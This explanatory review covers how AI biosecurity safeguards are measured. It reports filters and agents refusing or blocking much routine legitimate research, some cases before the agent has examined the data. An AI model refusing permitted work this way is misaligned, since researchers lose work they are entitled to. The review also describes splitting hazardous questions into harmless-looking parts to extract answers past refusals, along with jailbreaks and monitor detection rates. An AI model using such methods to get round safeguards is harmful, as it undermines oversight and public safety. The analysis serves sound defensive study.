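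Companies deliberately differ in strictness. Anthropic built a safety margin into Claude Fable 5's filter, so it also blocks content that is very likely benign. One reason it gives is that sophisticated attackers can make a dangerous task look like ordinary research. If a company can't reliably detect these disguised tasks, blocking the whole subject is a crude but sensible response, though it will also block many routine tasks.

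A company can also change how often a model refuses harmless prompts without changing how often it refuses dangerous ones, which doesn't fit well with the idea of a single trigger. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5.5 answered 37.3% of BioTIER's harmless prompts on 29 October and 56.7% a week later, while its refusals of dangerous prompts stayed near 99%. Those prompts were openly worded, though, and narrowing a filter might let more dangerous requests through when the hazard is hidden.

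Studies of other subjects disagree about whether refusing harmful prompts and refusing harmless ones usually go together. Deniz, Boshmaf and Khalil (2026), in *SSP-Bench*, found a strong link between the two across 24 models, using prompts with no attached data that could conceal a hazard. General strictness could explain the link, as could the deliberately risky-sounding wording of the harmless prompts. Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, found almost no relationship (−0.03) between how often 21 open-weight models refused benign prompts and how often they gave unsafe answers to toxic ones. They ran the models themselves, without a company's filter, so the result fits the idea that filters create much of the link in BioSecBench-Refusal. However, their prompts mostly concerned hate speech and social bias, and they counted a safe answer as a success even when the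 model didn't refuse.

LatchBio has better evidence for its view than the correlation. Nearly every configuration stopped more of the routine tasks than the hidden-hazard ones, whereas a safeguard that responded to the real hazard should have done the reverse. Many blocks also came before the agent had begun to reason about the task, when the filter had the request but no results from any analysis, so a hazard that only analysis can reveal could hardly have caused them.

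The number of blocks also depends on the harness. In BioSecBench-Function, the provider blocked Claude Opus 5 in 57 of 333 runs under Claude Code, Anthropic's own harness, but in only 31 of 333 under Mini-SWE-Agent. The tasks and the model were the same, so the biology can't account for the difference. The cause might be different text around the tasks, or the agent may have taken different steps and exposed different material to the filter.

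"Wording" could mean particular words or the general subject of the text, and a study of computer security suggests that the subject matters more. In *Defensive Refusal Bias*, Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026) collected 2,390 legitimate requests from a competition in which students defend computer networks against professional attackers. Three models from 2024 refused 30.5% of the requests containing words such as "exploit" and 11.2% of the rest.

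Keywords were of little use when Campbell and colleagues tried to predict which requests the models would refuse. They measured the predictions by AUC, the chance that a predictor ranks a randomly chosen refused request above a randomly chosen answered one, so guessing gives 0.5. Alarming words and claims of authorisation together gave 0.572, while a numerical representation of the whole request's meaning gave 0.827. The researchers conclude that the models respond to a request's similarity to harmful content and fail to take account of its purpose.

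Wording alone still had some effect. The models refused 21.8% of requests in which students said they were authorised defenders, and 13.7% of the same tasks after the researchers removed that statement. This result may not apply to biology filters in 2026, because the models were older, the requests concerned a different subject, and the researchers identified refusals by pattern matching.

LatchBio's claim is best supported in a narrower form, that most safeguards in its July test responded to the apparent subject of the request rather than to what the data contained. It is still unclear whether particular words matter beyond that. A good test would change the alarming words while keeping a task's data fixed, then swap harmless data for hazardous data while keeping the words fixed. RefusalBench did something similar by changing only the protein within each set of tasks. BioSecBench-Refusal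 can't consist entirely of matched pairs, because it has 61 tasks on one side and 46 on the other.

### A model that examined the data

By September, an updated version of xAI's Grok 4.6 was an exception to the July pattern. LatchBio found that it was the only model to score above 50% on both refusing hidden-hazard tasks and completing routine ones, whichever harness it used. It refused 59.2% of the hidden-hazard tasks and completed 64.8% of the routine ones, according to xAI, and its combined score averaged 62.1% across harnesses.

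Nearly all of these refusals came from the model itself. In its transcripts, Grok examined the files before deciding, and often refused because their contents conflicted with the stated purpose. Its decisions also depended on what an experiment would produce, so it would help to neutralise a toxin but not to redesign one. This is consistent with the results from BioSecBench-Function, whose tasks had no hidden hazard and where xAI's Grok models refused only nine of 1,332 runs.

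So an agent doesn't have to rely on how the request looks. The result calls for some caution, because it comes from a company that sells safety testing and xAI promoted it on the day it appeared. The updated Grok also did much better than the versions of Grok 4.6 that LatchBio had tested earlier, so xAI may have trained it on similar tasks. xAI is less likely to have trained it on the benchmark's own tasks, because LatchBio restricts access to the full set.

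Even this result is modest. Grok missed about four in ten hidden hazards and failed to complete about a third of the routine work. Its Youden's J is at least 0.24 (0.592 − 0.352). Grok 4.20 had a J of 0.79 on RefusalBench when its refusals of dual-use prompts are compared with its refusals of benign ones. An Opus configuration had refused slightly more of the hidden hazards in July (62%), but the Opus models also refused the most legitimate research, whereas Grok completed most of the routine work.

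### Finding the hazard first

In a direct request the hazard is explicit, so the model only has to decide whether to help. When the hazard is hidden in the data, the model must first recognise it. Suppose an agent recognises a quarter of the hazards and refuses 96% of those. It will refuse 24% of the hazardous tasks (0.25 × 0.96), unless it also refuses some for other reasons. More refusal training could raise that rate by at most one percentage point, while better analysis of the data could raise it much more.

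Current agents probably struggle to recognize hazards in data. On BioSecBench-Function, they correctly identified biological function 42.9% of the time from laboratory measurements, but only 24.1% from a molecule's structure and 23.6% from its sequence. The structure and sequence figures are based on only 16 and eight tasks, respectively, and Wang and colleagues chose tasks that agents tend to fail. The figures may also understate how many hazards an agent could catch, because it may notice that a protein looks dangerous without being able to say exactly what it does.

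The same weakness limits what we can infer about misuse from a low refusal rate. An agent that accepts a hidden-hazard task may not give useful help, because if it can't tell what a protein does, it may also get the analysis wrong. As agents improve at biology, they should get better at both spotting the hazard and completing the task, and we can't tell from the refusal rate alone which is improving faster.

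## Measuring what separate safe answers give away together

BioSecBench-Refusal puts the whole hazard into one task, so a capable enough agent could find it. When a user splits a goal across several requests, none of them may contain anything dangerous. A model could refuse every forbidden question and still give the user the forbidden information through a series of individually harmless answers.

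Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *LLM Censorship*, argued that knowledgeable users could assemble forbidden text from permitted pieces, and that a company couldn't prevent this without severely limiting the model's usefulness. They wanted companies to treat this as a computer security problem, where monitoring users and controlling access reduce risks that nobody can eliminate. Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024), in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, argued early on that people can misuse combinations of models even when each is safe by itself.

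Most of the 2023 team then worked out how to measure the problem in *Breach by a Thousand Leaks* (Glukhov, Han and colleagues, 2025). The paper distinguishes two kinds of adversary. A "security adversary" wants the model to produce a particular forbidden reply, and either gets it or doesn't. An "inferential adversary" wants to learn something and doesn't mind if every reply looks innocent. Refusal rates measure protection against only the security adversary, so even a perfect refusal record can't show that a model is safe from the inferential one.

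### Belief before and belief after

The measure needs a forbidden question and its correct answer. Let p₀ be the probability that the questioner assigns to the correct answer before consulting the model, and let p₁ be the probability they assign to it after taking all the model's replies into account.

Glukhov and colleagues start from log(p₁/p₀), where p₀ and p₁ are the probabilities the questioner assigns to an answer before and after seeing the replies. The value is zero if the replies changed nothing, and in base 2 each doubling of the probability adds one bit. Checking only whether the questioner's best guess has become correct would miss a guess that goes from hesitant to certain.

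The ratio alone has a flaw. A questioner who goes from 0.1 to 0.9 now almost knows the answer, while one who goes from 0.001 to 0.009 still has no idea. Both probabilities have grown ninefold, so both score 3.17 bits. To separate them, the team multiplies by the final probability:

L = p₁ × log₂(p₁ / p₀)

The leakage, L, is 2.85 bits for the questioner who almost knows and 0.03 bits for the one who doesn't. If the replies are misleading and p₁ falls below p₀, L is negative. When several answers would count as forbidden, L is the sum over them.

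Suppose someone draws the queen of hearts from a pack of 52 cards and shows it to a model that must never name it. A user's initial chance of guessing the card is p₀ = 1/52, or about 0.019. The model will give the card's suit in one chat and its rank in another.

| What the user learns | Cards left | p₁ | Leakage |
|---|---|---|---|
| The suit | 13 | 0.077 | 0.15 bits |
| The rank | 4 | 0.25 | 0.93 bits |
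| Both | 1 | 1 | 5.70 bits |

This model would score 100% on a refusal test because it refuses whenever anyone asks it to name the card, even though the user now knows the card. The two answers leak 1.08 bits if we measure them separately and add the results, and more than five times as much if we measure them together. The gap arises because the weight p₁ stays small until the second answer makes the user certain.

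### A limit on leakage

Glukhov and colleagues propose that a safeguard should guarantee that the answers to any k questions leak no more than a set maximum, ε (epsilon). Since a model's replies can vary, the limit applies to the average leakage over the replies it might give. It must hold even for the worst choice of questions, and for every questioner in a specified group, whatever each believed at the start.

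Nobody can check every combination of k questions, so the team sets a limit of ε for a single question and uses it to derive a limit for k questions. Under conditions described below, that limit is k × ε.

The requirement about starting beliefs matters because how much an answer leaks depends on what the user already knows. The card's rank leaks 0.93 bits to a user who knows nothing, but 3.70 bits to one who already knows the suit, because it raises the probability from 1/13 to 1. Without a safeguard, ε is therefore at least 3.70, and k × ε for two questions is at least 7.40, which covers the true total of 5.70. A company that tested only on users who knew nothing would calculate 2 × 0.93, or about 1.85, less than a third of the real leakage.

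### Why the limit costs usefulness

A model can keep within the limit by withholding some answers at random. Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024), in the preprint of the same paper, calculated how much usefulness this loses. Let w be the most that a single unprotected reply could leak. The model gives its real answer with probability t = ε / w and otherwise returns nothing, which reduces the average leakage to ε. If an empty reply is worth nothing to a legitimate user, usefulness also falls to t times its former level.

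With w = 3.70 for the card, a limit of 0.37 bits per question gives t = 0.1, so the model answers one question in ten. This limit is still too high for a persistent user, because over twenty questions it allows a total of 7.40 bits, more than enough to identify the card. To keep the total for twenty questions to 0.37 bits, the model could answer only one question in 200.

A cleverer safeguard might do better than random silence, but the published paper also has a bound that applies to any safeguard with limit ε:

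U ≤ ε + H + R

U is the information a legitimate user gains about their own question. H is how much of that question would remain unanswered for someone who had the forbidden knowledge. R is how much the reply reveals about answers that aren't forbidden. A company has to use the combination of forbidden question and questioner that makes H + R smallest.

Suppose the company forbids revealing any card's identity, and a user wants only the card's colour, which is one bit of information. Anyone who knows the card knows its colour, so H is zero. Every card counts as forbidden, so R is also zero. With ε at 0.37, the user can gain at most 0.37 of that bit. A user who asks about a card from a different pack is less restricted, because knowing the first card reveals nothing about the second, so H is large.

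The loss of usefulness therefore depends on how far legitimate and dangerous knowledge overlap. Glukhov and colleagues call the trade-off inevitable, which is fair for dual-use subjects. Makers of live vaccines, for example, want much of the same knowledge as an attacker. But the bound is only a ceiling on usefulness and doesn't measure how much a biology student would lose in practice. For most users of a general chatbot, H is probably so large that the ceiling makes no difference.

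### Assumptions, and what a company could measure

Someone first has to list the forbidden questions and the answers that count as forbidden. This is trivial for a card but very hard for biology, where experts disagree about which knowledge is dangerous. The guarantee covers only the starting beliefs the company thought to include. It also covers only k questions, so the company has to know which questions come from the same person.

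The total of k × ε also requires that the replies to different questions don't depend on each other once the truth is fixed. The suit and the rank meet this condition because each follows from the card alone. If replies are connected in some other way, the formula for the total has an extra term for the connection. The formula also assumes that the questions arrive in separate chats, so the safeguard can't take earlier answers into account. That assumption need not hold for a company that keeps a record of each user's questions.

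The random safeguard requires that a withheld reply reveal nothing. Withholding replies at random meets this requirement, but an ordinary refusal may not, since the user can at least infer from it that the subject is sensitive.

A company could measure leakage for a fixed list of multiple-choice questions by using a second language model as the questioner, because software can read the probability that a model gives to each option. It could not read a person's beliefs this way, know what a user has already learned from a library or a rival's chatbot, or search all possible sets of questions for the worst one. Any figure it obtained would therefore be a minimum. High leakage would show a real problem, but a low score would not prove safety, because the questioner might only have asked poor questions. A high refusal rate does not prove safety either, and leakage is at least the right thing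 to measure.

Companies have more control over how much each reply exposes. *Bits Leaked per Query* (Kaneko and Baldwin, 2025) measured a related quantity on seven models, the amount each reply reveals to an attacker about some hidden property of the model. Attackers needed about a thousand queries when they saw only the answer, about a hundred when they also saw the model's numerical scores for possible next words, and a few dozen when they saw its full reasoning. These were attacks on the safeguards themselves rather than sets of harmless questions, so the numbers don't apply to divided requests.

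### A test on models from 2024

Glukhov and colleagues tried their measure on WMDP, a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge, with open models that are now more than two years old. They kept the questions that at least one of two safety filters flagged, which left 126 in biology, 283 in chemistry and 335 in computer security. They used a small model as the questioner and recorded its probabilities for the answer options before and after it exchanged up to six messages with a much larger model behind filters. The small model sent decomposed requests in one version of the test and, in the other, used PAIR, an automated attack that rewords a request until the larger model answers.

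The decomposed requests leaked more on average than PAIR and set off the filters less often. They kept their advantage when the larger model had undergone extra refusal training or unlearning. The published paper shows these results mainly in charts, but the preprint has numbers from an earlier, smaller test. In that test, decomposed requests leaked 1.5 to 2.4 times as much as PAIR, depending on the small model and the subject, though one of the four differences could easily have been due to chance.

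The test shows that information can leak even when the filters work, but it isn't a good guide to how much current models leak. Brown and colleagues criticise earlier tests of decomposed requests, including this one, for using questions that leading models answer without refusing or that people have to check by hand. Selecting flagged questions addresses part of that criticism, but the filters were stricter than the experts, who didn't consider WMDP's questions explicitly dangerous. The format also made the questioner's task easier, because it only had to choose among the answers supplied. And p₀ was the small model's immediate guess, so some of the gain may have come from working through the question in stages rather than from anything the larger model disclosed.

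### When the information is already public

Much of what a model gives away is in textbooks. If p₀ is a small model's unaided guess, the measure counts all of this textbook material as leakage, even though withholding it would protect nobody. Brown and colleagues found that internet searches and unguarded open models were enough to solve most existing safety tasks. Anthropic believes testers should compare AI's usefulness with that of the most accessible alternative, the internet.

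This objection is a good reason to choose a different p₀, which doesn't have to be an unaided guess, but it doesn't affect the rest of the argument. If a newspaper has already printed the card's suit, then p₀ is 1/13, the model leaks nothing by giving the suit, and the total falls from 5.70 bits to 3.70. Brown and colleagues similarly subtract what an attacker could do with a weak unguarded model alone when they measure misuse uplift.

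How much remains after such a correction depends on the models. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024), a sceptical review, concluded that the models of its time posed no immediate risk, but found the research immature and often speculative. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, have since found a large benefit in biology work done on a computer. They gave 57 people with little biology experience problems from eight sets, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Those with access to language models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). So these novices got something from the models that they didn't find by searching. However, the study measured the effect of all the models' help and didn't isolate what came from individually harmless answers.

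A person can also learn a good deal without becoming able to do anything dangerous. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial in which 153 novices spent eight weeks on practical laboratory tasks. Half had only the internet, and half also had language models without the companies' safety filters. Only 5.2% of the group with language models completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6% of the group without. With so few successes, the trial could easily have missed a modest benefit, and a later analysis of all the tasks together estimated a 1.4-fold improvement, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62.

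Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, went back to the participants' conversations and found that the models had often given incorrect advice. Wrong advice doesn't raise p₁, so at least some of the novices failed because too little correct information reached them, even though a great deal appeared to leak. The researchers also found that 2026 models no longer make several of the same mistakes, so a repeat of the trial might well find a larger effect.

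## The same dangerous biology questions asked whole and in parts

Leading models rarely refuse the WMDP questions that Glukhov and colleagues used, so those questions can't show whether splitting a request into parts avoids a refusal. Brown and colleagues built Benchmarks for Stateful Defenses (BSD) in 2025 to test this, and later revised their paper to cover newer models, including GPT-5. BSD is the most direct comparison available of the same hazardous questions asked whole and in parts.

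The test assumes an attacker has a weak open model without safeguards, which will attempt any question but often can't answer correctly, and a strong commercial model, which can answer correctly but refuses. Brown and colleagues consider this realistic because open models had trailed commercial ones by at least six months and can easily be stripped of their safety training. The attacker hopes to get the missing information by asking the strong model smaller questions that it will answer.

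### Why so few questions qualified

Each question had to meet three requirements:

1. Weak models fail it. Otherwise the attacker doesn't need the strong model.
2. Guarded models refuse it. Otherwise the attacker could simply ask.
3. Unguarded strong models can answer it. Otherwise the strong model has nothing to give away, however the attacker asks.

Existing questions tend to meet only one of the first two requirements. Weak models can't solve difficult mathematics problems, but no model refuses to answer them. Models refuse the requests in standard safety tests, but weak models can already answer most of those. Brown and colleagues tried both kinds and found no question that was both hard enough and consistently refused.

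The team therefore had GPT-4.1 write new biology questions, using WMDP's as a starting point, and filtered the results for correctness, harmfulness and difficulty. They did this in three rounds:

| Round | Candidates | Passed every filter |
|---|---|---|
| First | 3,000 | 15 (0.5%) |
| Second | 2,000 | 26 (1.3%) |
| Third | 2,500 | 16 (0.6%) |
| Total | 7,500 | 57 (0.8%) |

They then removed the seven questions most similar to others, which left 50. A survival rate of about 1% isn't surprising with three demanding filters. If each passed one question in five, only 0.8% would pass all three. The second round did better than the first after the team asked for questions on ten hazardous topics that the first had missed. Brown and colleagues haven't published the full set, and researchers have to apply for access.

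### Misuse rate and misuse uplift

The misuse rate is the percentage of BSD questions that an attacker answers correctly with a given method and set of models. Some of those answers may owe nothing to the strong model, so Brown and colleagues also measure misuse uplift:

misuse uplift = misuse rate with both models − misuse rate with the weak model alone

Suppose the weak model gets 30 of 100 questions right by itself and 45 with the strong model's help. The misuse rate is 45%, but the uplift is 15 percentage points, and a perfect safeguard on the strong model could have prevented only the 15 extra correct answers.

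In the main test, the weak model was Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. It sent smaller questions separately to the strong model, then used the replies to choose among the original question's four options. For comparison, the team sent each original question directly to the strong model.

| Strong model | Asked directly | Asked in parts | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.3% | 50.6% | +49.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.0% | 46.0% | +43.0 |
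| o3-mini | 77.7% | 81.2% | +3.5 |

The first two models gave almost no correct answers to the direct questions, but the attacker answered about half of the questions correctly by asking them in parts. OpenAI's o3-mini routinely answered the direct questions, so splitting them could help the attacker little.

### How much of the rise came from the strong model

These changes exaggerate how much the strong models gave away, because Brown and colleagues count a refusal as a wrong answer. GPT-5's direct score of 1.3% is far below the 25% expected from guessing. An attacker who guessed whenever GPT-5 refused would score about 26% (1.3% + 98.7% × 0.25), assuming GPT-5 refused every question it didn't answer correctly. The attacker could therefore get about half of the 49-point rise without any information from GPT-5.

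Even 25% may underestimate a guesser's score, since a question's options can hint at which one is right. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) reports that three models all correctly answered the same 405 of WMDP's 1,273 biology questions (31.81%) without seeing the question. If they had guessed independently, all three would have been right on only about 1.6%. GPT-4.1 used those questions as examples when writing BSD's, so the right options in BSD may stand out too. The difficulty filter should have removed many such questions, at least those with hints that a small model can detect.

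Brown and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-7B, the weak model, did no better than random on the whole questions. When it also answered the smaller questions itself, in place of the strong model, it scored between about 28% and 33%. This score is a better baseline because only the source of the replies changes. Against it, GPT-5's replies added 17 to 23 points and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's added 13 to 18. These gains are much smaller than the changes in the table, but they are real help from models that almost never answered the whole questions.

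The same subtraction gives o3-mini an uplift of 48 to 54 points, by far the largest of the three. Asking in parts made little difference because the attacker could already get most of the answers by asking directly, so judging the models by that difference alone would make o3-mini look the safest.

If GPT-5 without safeguards would score at least as high as o3-mini on the direct questions, asking in parts closed at most about two-fifths of the gap between the weak model's score and GPT-5's full ability (roughly 21 of 48 points, taking 30% as the weak model's score). So GPT-5's safeguards still blocked access to a good deal of its knowledge, though much less than its direct score of 1.3% suggests.

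### The parts that GPT-5 refused

GPT-5 answered only 48.3% of the parts. The attack is supposed to work because each part looks harmless, but GPT-5 evidently did not treat about half of them as harmless. The attacker still gained around 20 points from the parts GPT-5 answered.

A company therefore probably could not solve the problem by making its model refuse more of the parts. GPT-5 already refused about half, and the ones it answered were presumably closer to ordinary biology. A model strict enough to refuse those too would probably turn away many students and researchers with similar questions. Glukhov and colleagues predicted this kind of trade-off when they showed that a limit on leakage also limits usefulness. Measuring it here would require comparing how often the model refuses the parts with how often it refuses matched questions from legitimate users.

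### When splitting makes answers worse

Brown and colleagues tested whether splitting a hard question helps simply because it makes the models work through it in stages. They used WMDP's biology questions, which strong models answer without refusing. Asking these questions in parts gave lower accuracy than asking the strong model directly.

The result makes sense because splitting leaves the weak model to draw the final conclusion, and the strong model never receives the whole problem. An attacker therefore gains from splitting only when the strong model would have refused the whole question. In the main results too, splitting made a large difference with the two models that refused and almost none with o3-mini.

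The control isn't perfect, since WMDP's questions are easier than BSD's. A strong model may get an easy question right at the first attempt and gain nothing from working in stages, while stages might help with a harder question. But the test in which the weak model answered its own smaller questions addresses most of this concern. It went through the same stages on the BSD questions and scored at most 33%, so the rest of the rise most likely came from the strong models' answers.

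Brown and colleagues also compared asking in parts with several published jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a model into answering a request it would normally refuse. They allowed each method 12 calls to the strong model. Asking in parts did better than the jailbreaks, including those that use several turns of conversation. One likely reason is that jailbroken models often give vague or mistaken answers. A misuse rate counts only correct answers, so these replies don't raise it, though they would count as successes in a test that checks only whether the model refused.

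### Better open models leave less to gain

The uplift also depends on the weak model. In the revised paper, Brown and colleagues replaced Qwen2.5-7B with four much larger open models:

| Open model | Alone | With GPT-5 | With Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 68% | 78% | 88% |
| Qwen3-235B | 73% | 73% | 85% |
| Kimi K2 | 50% | 76% | 83% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 34% | 71% | 81% |

Llama and Kimi seem to gain the most, but this is partly the same counting problem as before, because both refused some of the questions when working alone and scored low as a result. The two Qwen models give a cleaner comparison. GPT-5 added 10 points to one and nothing to the other, while Gemini 2.5 added 20 and 12 respectively.

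BSD's first requirement, that weak models fail the questions, holds only for small models. Qwen3-235B alone got 73% of the questions right, well above the 50.6% that the small model reached with GPT-5's help. An attacker with Qwen3-235B would have had little use for GPT-5. The misuse rate was higher with the better open models even though the uplift was lower, because the attacker could do most of the task without the guarded model. A company that tracked only uplift would see it fall and miss the rise in overall danger.

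Brown and colleagues argue that the measurement would be useful even if open models caught up completely. A commercial service might still be faster or have tools that an open model lacks, and each might be better at different tasks. They also suggest that a weak model can stand in for a person without expertise, which would make BSD a cheap substitute for a trial with human volunteers.

The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues is a reason to be cautious about that last suggestion. Few of its novices completed the core tasks even with a language model's help, and those tasks are much harder than picking the right option out of four.

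### Cybersecurity

The team made 15 cybersecurity questions the same way. Asking in parts helped there too, but generally by less than in biology. Brown and colleagues attribute the smaller gain partly to the models' much lower refusal rates for cybersecurity, which leave fewer refusals to get around.

The effect is probably smaller because the cybersecurity safeguards stopped less to begin with, so it isn't evidence that they are stronger. With 15 questions, each one is worth almost seven percentage points, so the size of the effect is very uncertain.

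The real case that Brown and colleagues cite also comes from cybersecurity. In 2025 Anthropic reported that it had disrupted an espionage campaign whose operators had presented Claude with many individually plausible requests. This is evidence that attackers split up their goals in practice, though a single case can't show how often they do this or how much it helps them.

### What fifty questions can show

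Fifty questions is a small set. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, give the usual formula for the standard error of a score, which measures how much it would vary if the test used a different sample of similar questions:

standard error = √(p × (1 − p) / N)

Here p is the score and N is the number of questions. GPT-5 scored 50.6% on 50 questions, so the standard error is about seven points. The usual 95% interval extends about twice that far in each direction, from roughly 37% to 64%.

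Bowyer and colleagues warn that intervals from this formula are usually too narrow when a test has fewer than a few hundred questions. In their simulations with 100 questions, 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. The formula works especially badly for scores near zero. For GPT-5's direct score of 1.3%, its interval includes negative scores. The Wilson interval, one of the alternatives Bowyer and colleagues recommend, runs from about 0.2% to 9%.

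The two ranges are far from overlapping, so chance can't explain the difference between asking GPT-5 directly and asking it in parts. The uplift is less certain. If we assume that the weak model's score is 30% and that the two scores are independent, GPT-5's uplift is about 21 points, give or take 19. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's is 16 points, give or take 19, a range that includes zero.

This calculation gives a range that is somewhat too wide, because every method was tested on the same 50 questions. A question that is hard for the weak model alone is probably hard for the pair too, so comparing them question by question would give a narrower range. The scores also seem to be averages over repeated runs, since a single run of 50 questions can produce only multiples of 2%. Averaging reduces the effect of random variation in a model's replies, but it can't make up for having few questions. That may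 be why the margins Brown and colleagues report for the larger open models are only two to six points.

They also made a larger set of 126 easier biology questions and tested it with an even smaller weak model and Llama 3.1 8B as the guarded one. The misuse rate was 40% for Llama alone and 84% when it was asked in parts. That gap is too large to be due to chance. It makes the direction of the main result more convincing, but because the models are small and the questions are easy, it doesn't help much in estimating the size of the effect for GPT-5.

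### An answer key that models agreed on

BSD's answer key relies on agreement between strong models rather than on answers written by an expert panel. This is practical when the questions are dangerous and there are thousands of candidates to check, but models can agree on a wrong answer.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) examined four-option questions that two models had both got wrong. If the models had chosen at random among the three wrong options, they would have picked the same one a third of the time, but they did so substantially more often. More accurate models shared more of their mistakes, which is a problem for a method that relies on strong models to check each other.

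GPT-4.1, which wrote BSD's questions, can be consistently wrong. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Ding (2026) collected 50 answers from it to each of a set of graduate-level science questions. When at least 80% of the answers agreed, the majority answer was still wrong 48% of the time. Checking with another company's model wouldn't catch every error. GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5 both got 15 of the shared questions wrong, and they chose the same wrong option on 10 of them, about twice as many as Ding would expect by chance. Some of the questions may have had faulty official answers, which would make the models look worse than they are.

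In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) found a similar problem when pairs of open models judged whether statements were true. In the worst case, 37% of the statements that both models accepted were false. Pairing models from different families made their errors less correlated, but on one measure the rate at which both accepted a false statement fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%.

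These figures aren't estimates of the errors in BSD, where the questions and checks were different. But BSD's difficulty filter could raise the share of questions with wrong keys, because such questions look difficult. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 candidates have a wrong key. The weak model matches the key on 60% of the sound questions and 10% of the faulty ones, and the filter keeps the questions where the model doesn't match. That leaves 380 sound questions and 45 faulty ones, so the faulty share rises from 5% to nearly 11%.

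Errors in the answer key can't by themselves explain the jump from 1.3% when the attacker asks directly to 50.6% when it asks in parts, because the same key is used for both. But they do affect what the scores mean. If the key contains errors, a misuse rate of 50.6% means that the attacker agreed with the strong models on about half of the questions, and some of those answers might not work in practice. The highest score in Brown and colleagues' tests, 88%, suggests that most answers in the key are either correct or errors that Gemini 2.5 also makes.

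The questions are multiple-choice, but a real attacker would have no list of options. This is another reason not to treat the misuse rate as the share of harmful tasks someone could carry out.

### How far the results apply to newer models

Claude 3.5 Sonnet came out in 2024, and GPT-5 and o3-mini in 2025. Safeguards have changed a good deal since. Three models would also be a narrow sample of today's models, since Marshall and colleagues found that rates of compliance with direct requests differed by more than 90 percentage points across 52 models.

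Some evidence suggests that newer models are better at recognising a hidden purpose. *ABC-Bench* (2026) includes a biology task whose prompt conceals its harmful aim. GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6 refused it every time, whereas the older Claude Sonnet 4 never did. But those models were given the complete task, so they could infer its purpose. When a model is given only one part, that part may not reveal the purpose, and better judgement would then help less.

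Provider blocks might make more difference. The broad filter Claude Fable 5 had at launch would presumably have blocked most of the parts as well as the whole questions. Anthropic has since narrowed the filter, and only a new run of BSD would show how many parts now get through.

Open models have improved over the same period, so a new run would also need a more capable weak model and harder questions. The 2025 scores are good evidence that a model can refuse a question and still help someone answer it, but they don't reliably show how much a particular model would help an attacker today.

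### Detecting the parts

Brown and colleagues then tested whether a monitor could spot this kind of attack. They first gave prompts one at a time to Llama Guard 3 8B, a model Meta trained to classify text as safe or unsafe. Some prompts came from BSD's questions, which they labelled unsafe, and others from WMDP's, which they labelled safe. They ran the test once with jailbreak prompts and once with the smaller questions.

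The monitor's score is its AUC, or "area under the curve". The curve plots the share of unsafe prompts the monitor catches against the share of safe ones it wrongly flags, as its alarm threshold changes. The AUC is the chance that the monitor gives a randomly chosen unsafe prompt a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen safe one. A perfect monitor scores 1, and random guessing scores 0.5.

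Suppose a monitor gives three unsafe prompts suspicion scores of 90, 60 and 40, and two safe prompts scores of 50 and 30. Of the six possible pairs of an unsafe and a safe prompt, the unsafe prompt has the higher score in all but one, the pair with scores of 40 and 50. The AUC is therefore 5/6, or about 0.83.

Llama Guard's AUC was 0.71 for jailbreaks but only 0.60 for the parts, which isn't much better than chance. The researchers then trained it further on a fifth of the prompts, and its AUC rose to 0.89 for jailbreaks and 0.76 for the parts. This test favours the defender, because a company wouldn't usually have so many labelled examples of an attack.

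The internal activity of another model, Llama 3 8B, suggests why the parts are harder to detect. Jailbreak prompts, which usually still contain the harmful request, produced activity closer to that of the refused BSD questions. The parts, which may not contain the request, produced activity like that of the WMDP questions that models answer.

That also makes the labels debatable. The researchers counted every part of a BSD question as unsafe, including any that a biology teacher might ask. A monitor that passed such a part would be scored as wrong, even though passing that message may be the right decision. An AUC of 0.60 therefore reflects the limits of judging messages one at a time as well as the faults of Llama Guard. The improvement after training is also hard to interpret, because the monitor might have learned to recognise differences in style or subject between the two sets of questions.

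Brown and colleagues next gave the monitor more to work with. They simulated users with between 10 and 400 past requests, and had the monitor judge each user from a short record of that user's most suspicious requests. This is a stateful defence, and it helped one of the two monitors far more than the other:

| Monitor | AUC, one request at a time | AUC, judging the user |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B, with extra training | 0.76 | 0.79 |
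| Llama 3 70B | 0.71 | 0.86 |

The larger model was worse at judging single requests but much better at judging users. Brown and colleagues attribute this to its greater ability to reason about several pieces of text together. The 70-billion-parameter model is now old, but the advantage of seeing the whole series of requests has held up in later tests, including those in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026). Brown and colleagues' best monitor still raised too many false alarms when they set it to catch most of the harmful activity.

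## Agents given a harmful task whole or step by step

DecompBench, a benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University, makes the same kind of comparison as BSD and includes models from 2026. It tests harmful actions in office and software systems, such as tampering with invoices or corrupting a company's database, rather than hazardous knowledge. It is still relevant because the same agents attempt every task both whole and divided into steps. The results are easier to check than answers about biology, since a script can usually test, for example, whether an invoice has changed.

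### Four requirements for a task

Kothamasu, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, set four requirements for the tasks:

1. The whole task is inherently harmful.
2. It takes a sequence of steps that depend on one another, so no single action completes it.
3. Each step looks harmless on its own.
4. A weak model without safeguards can't complete the whole task.

BSD's questions also had to meet the fourth requirement. The third is the hardest to meet with tasks from older benchmarks because those tasks weren't written to be divided, so a single step may still reveal the harmful purpose.

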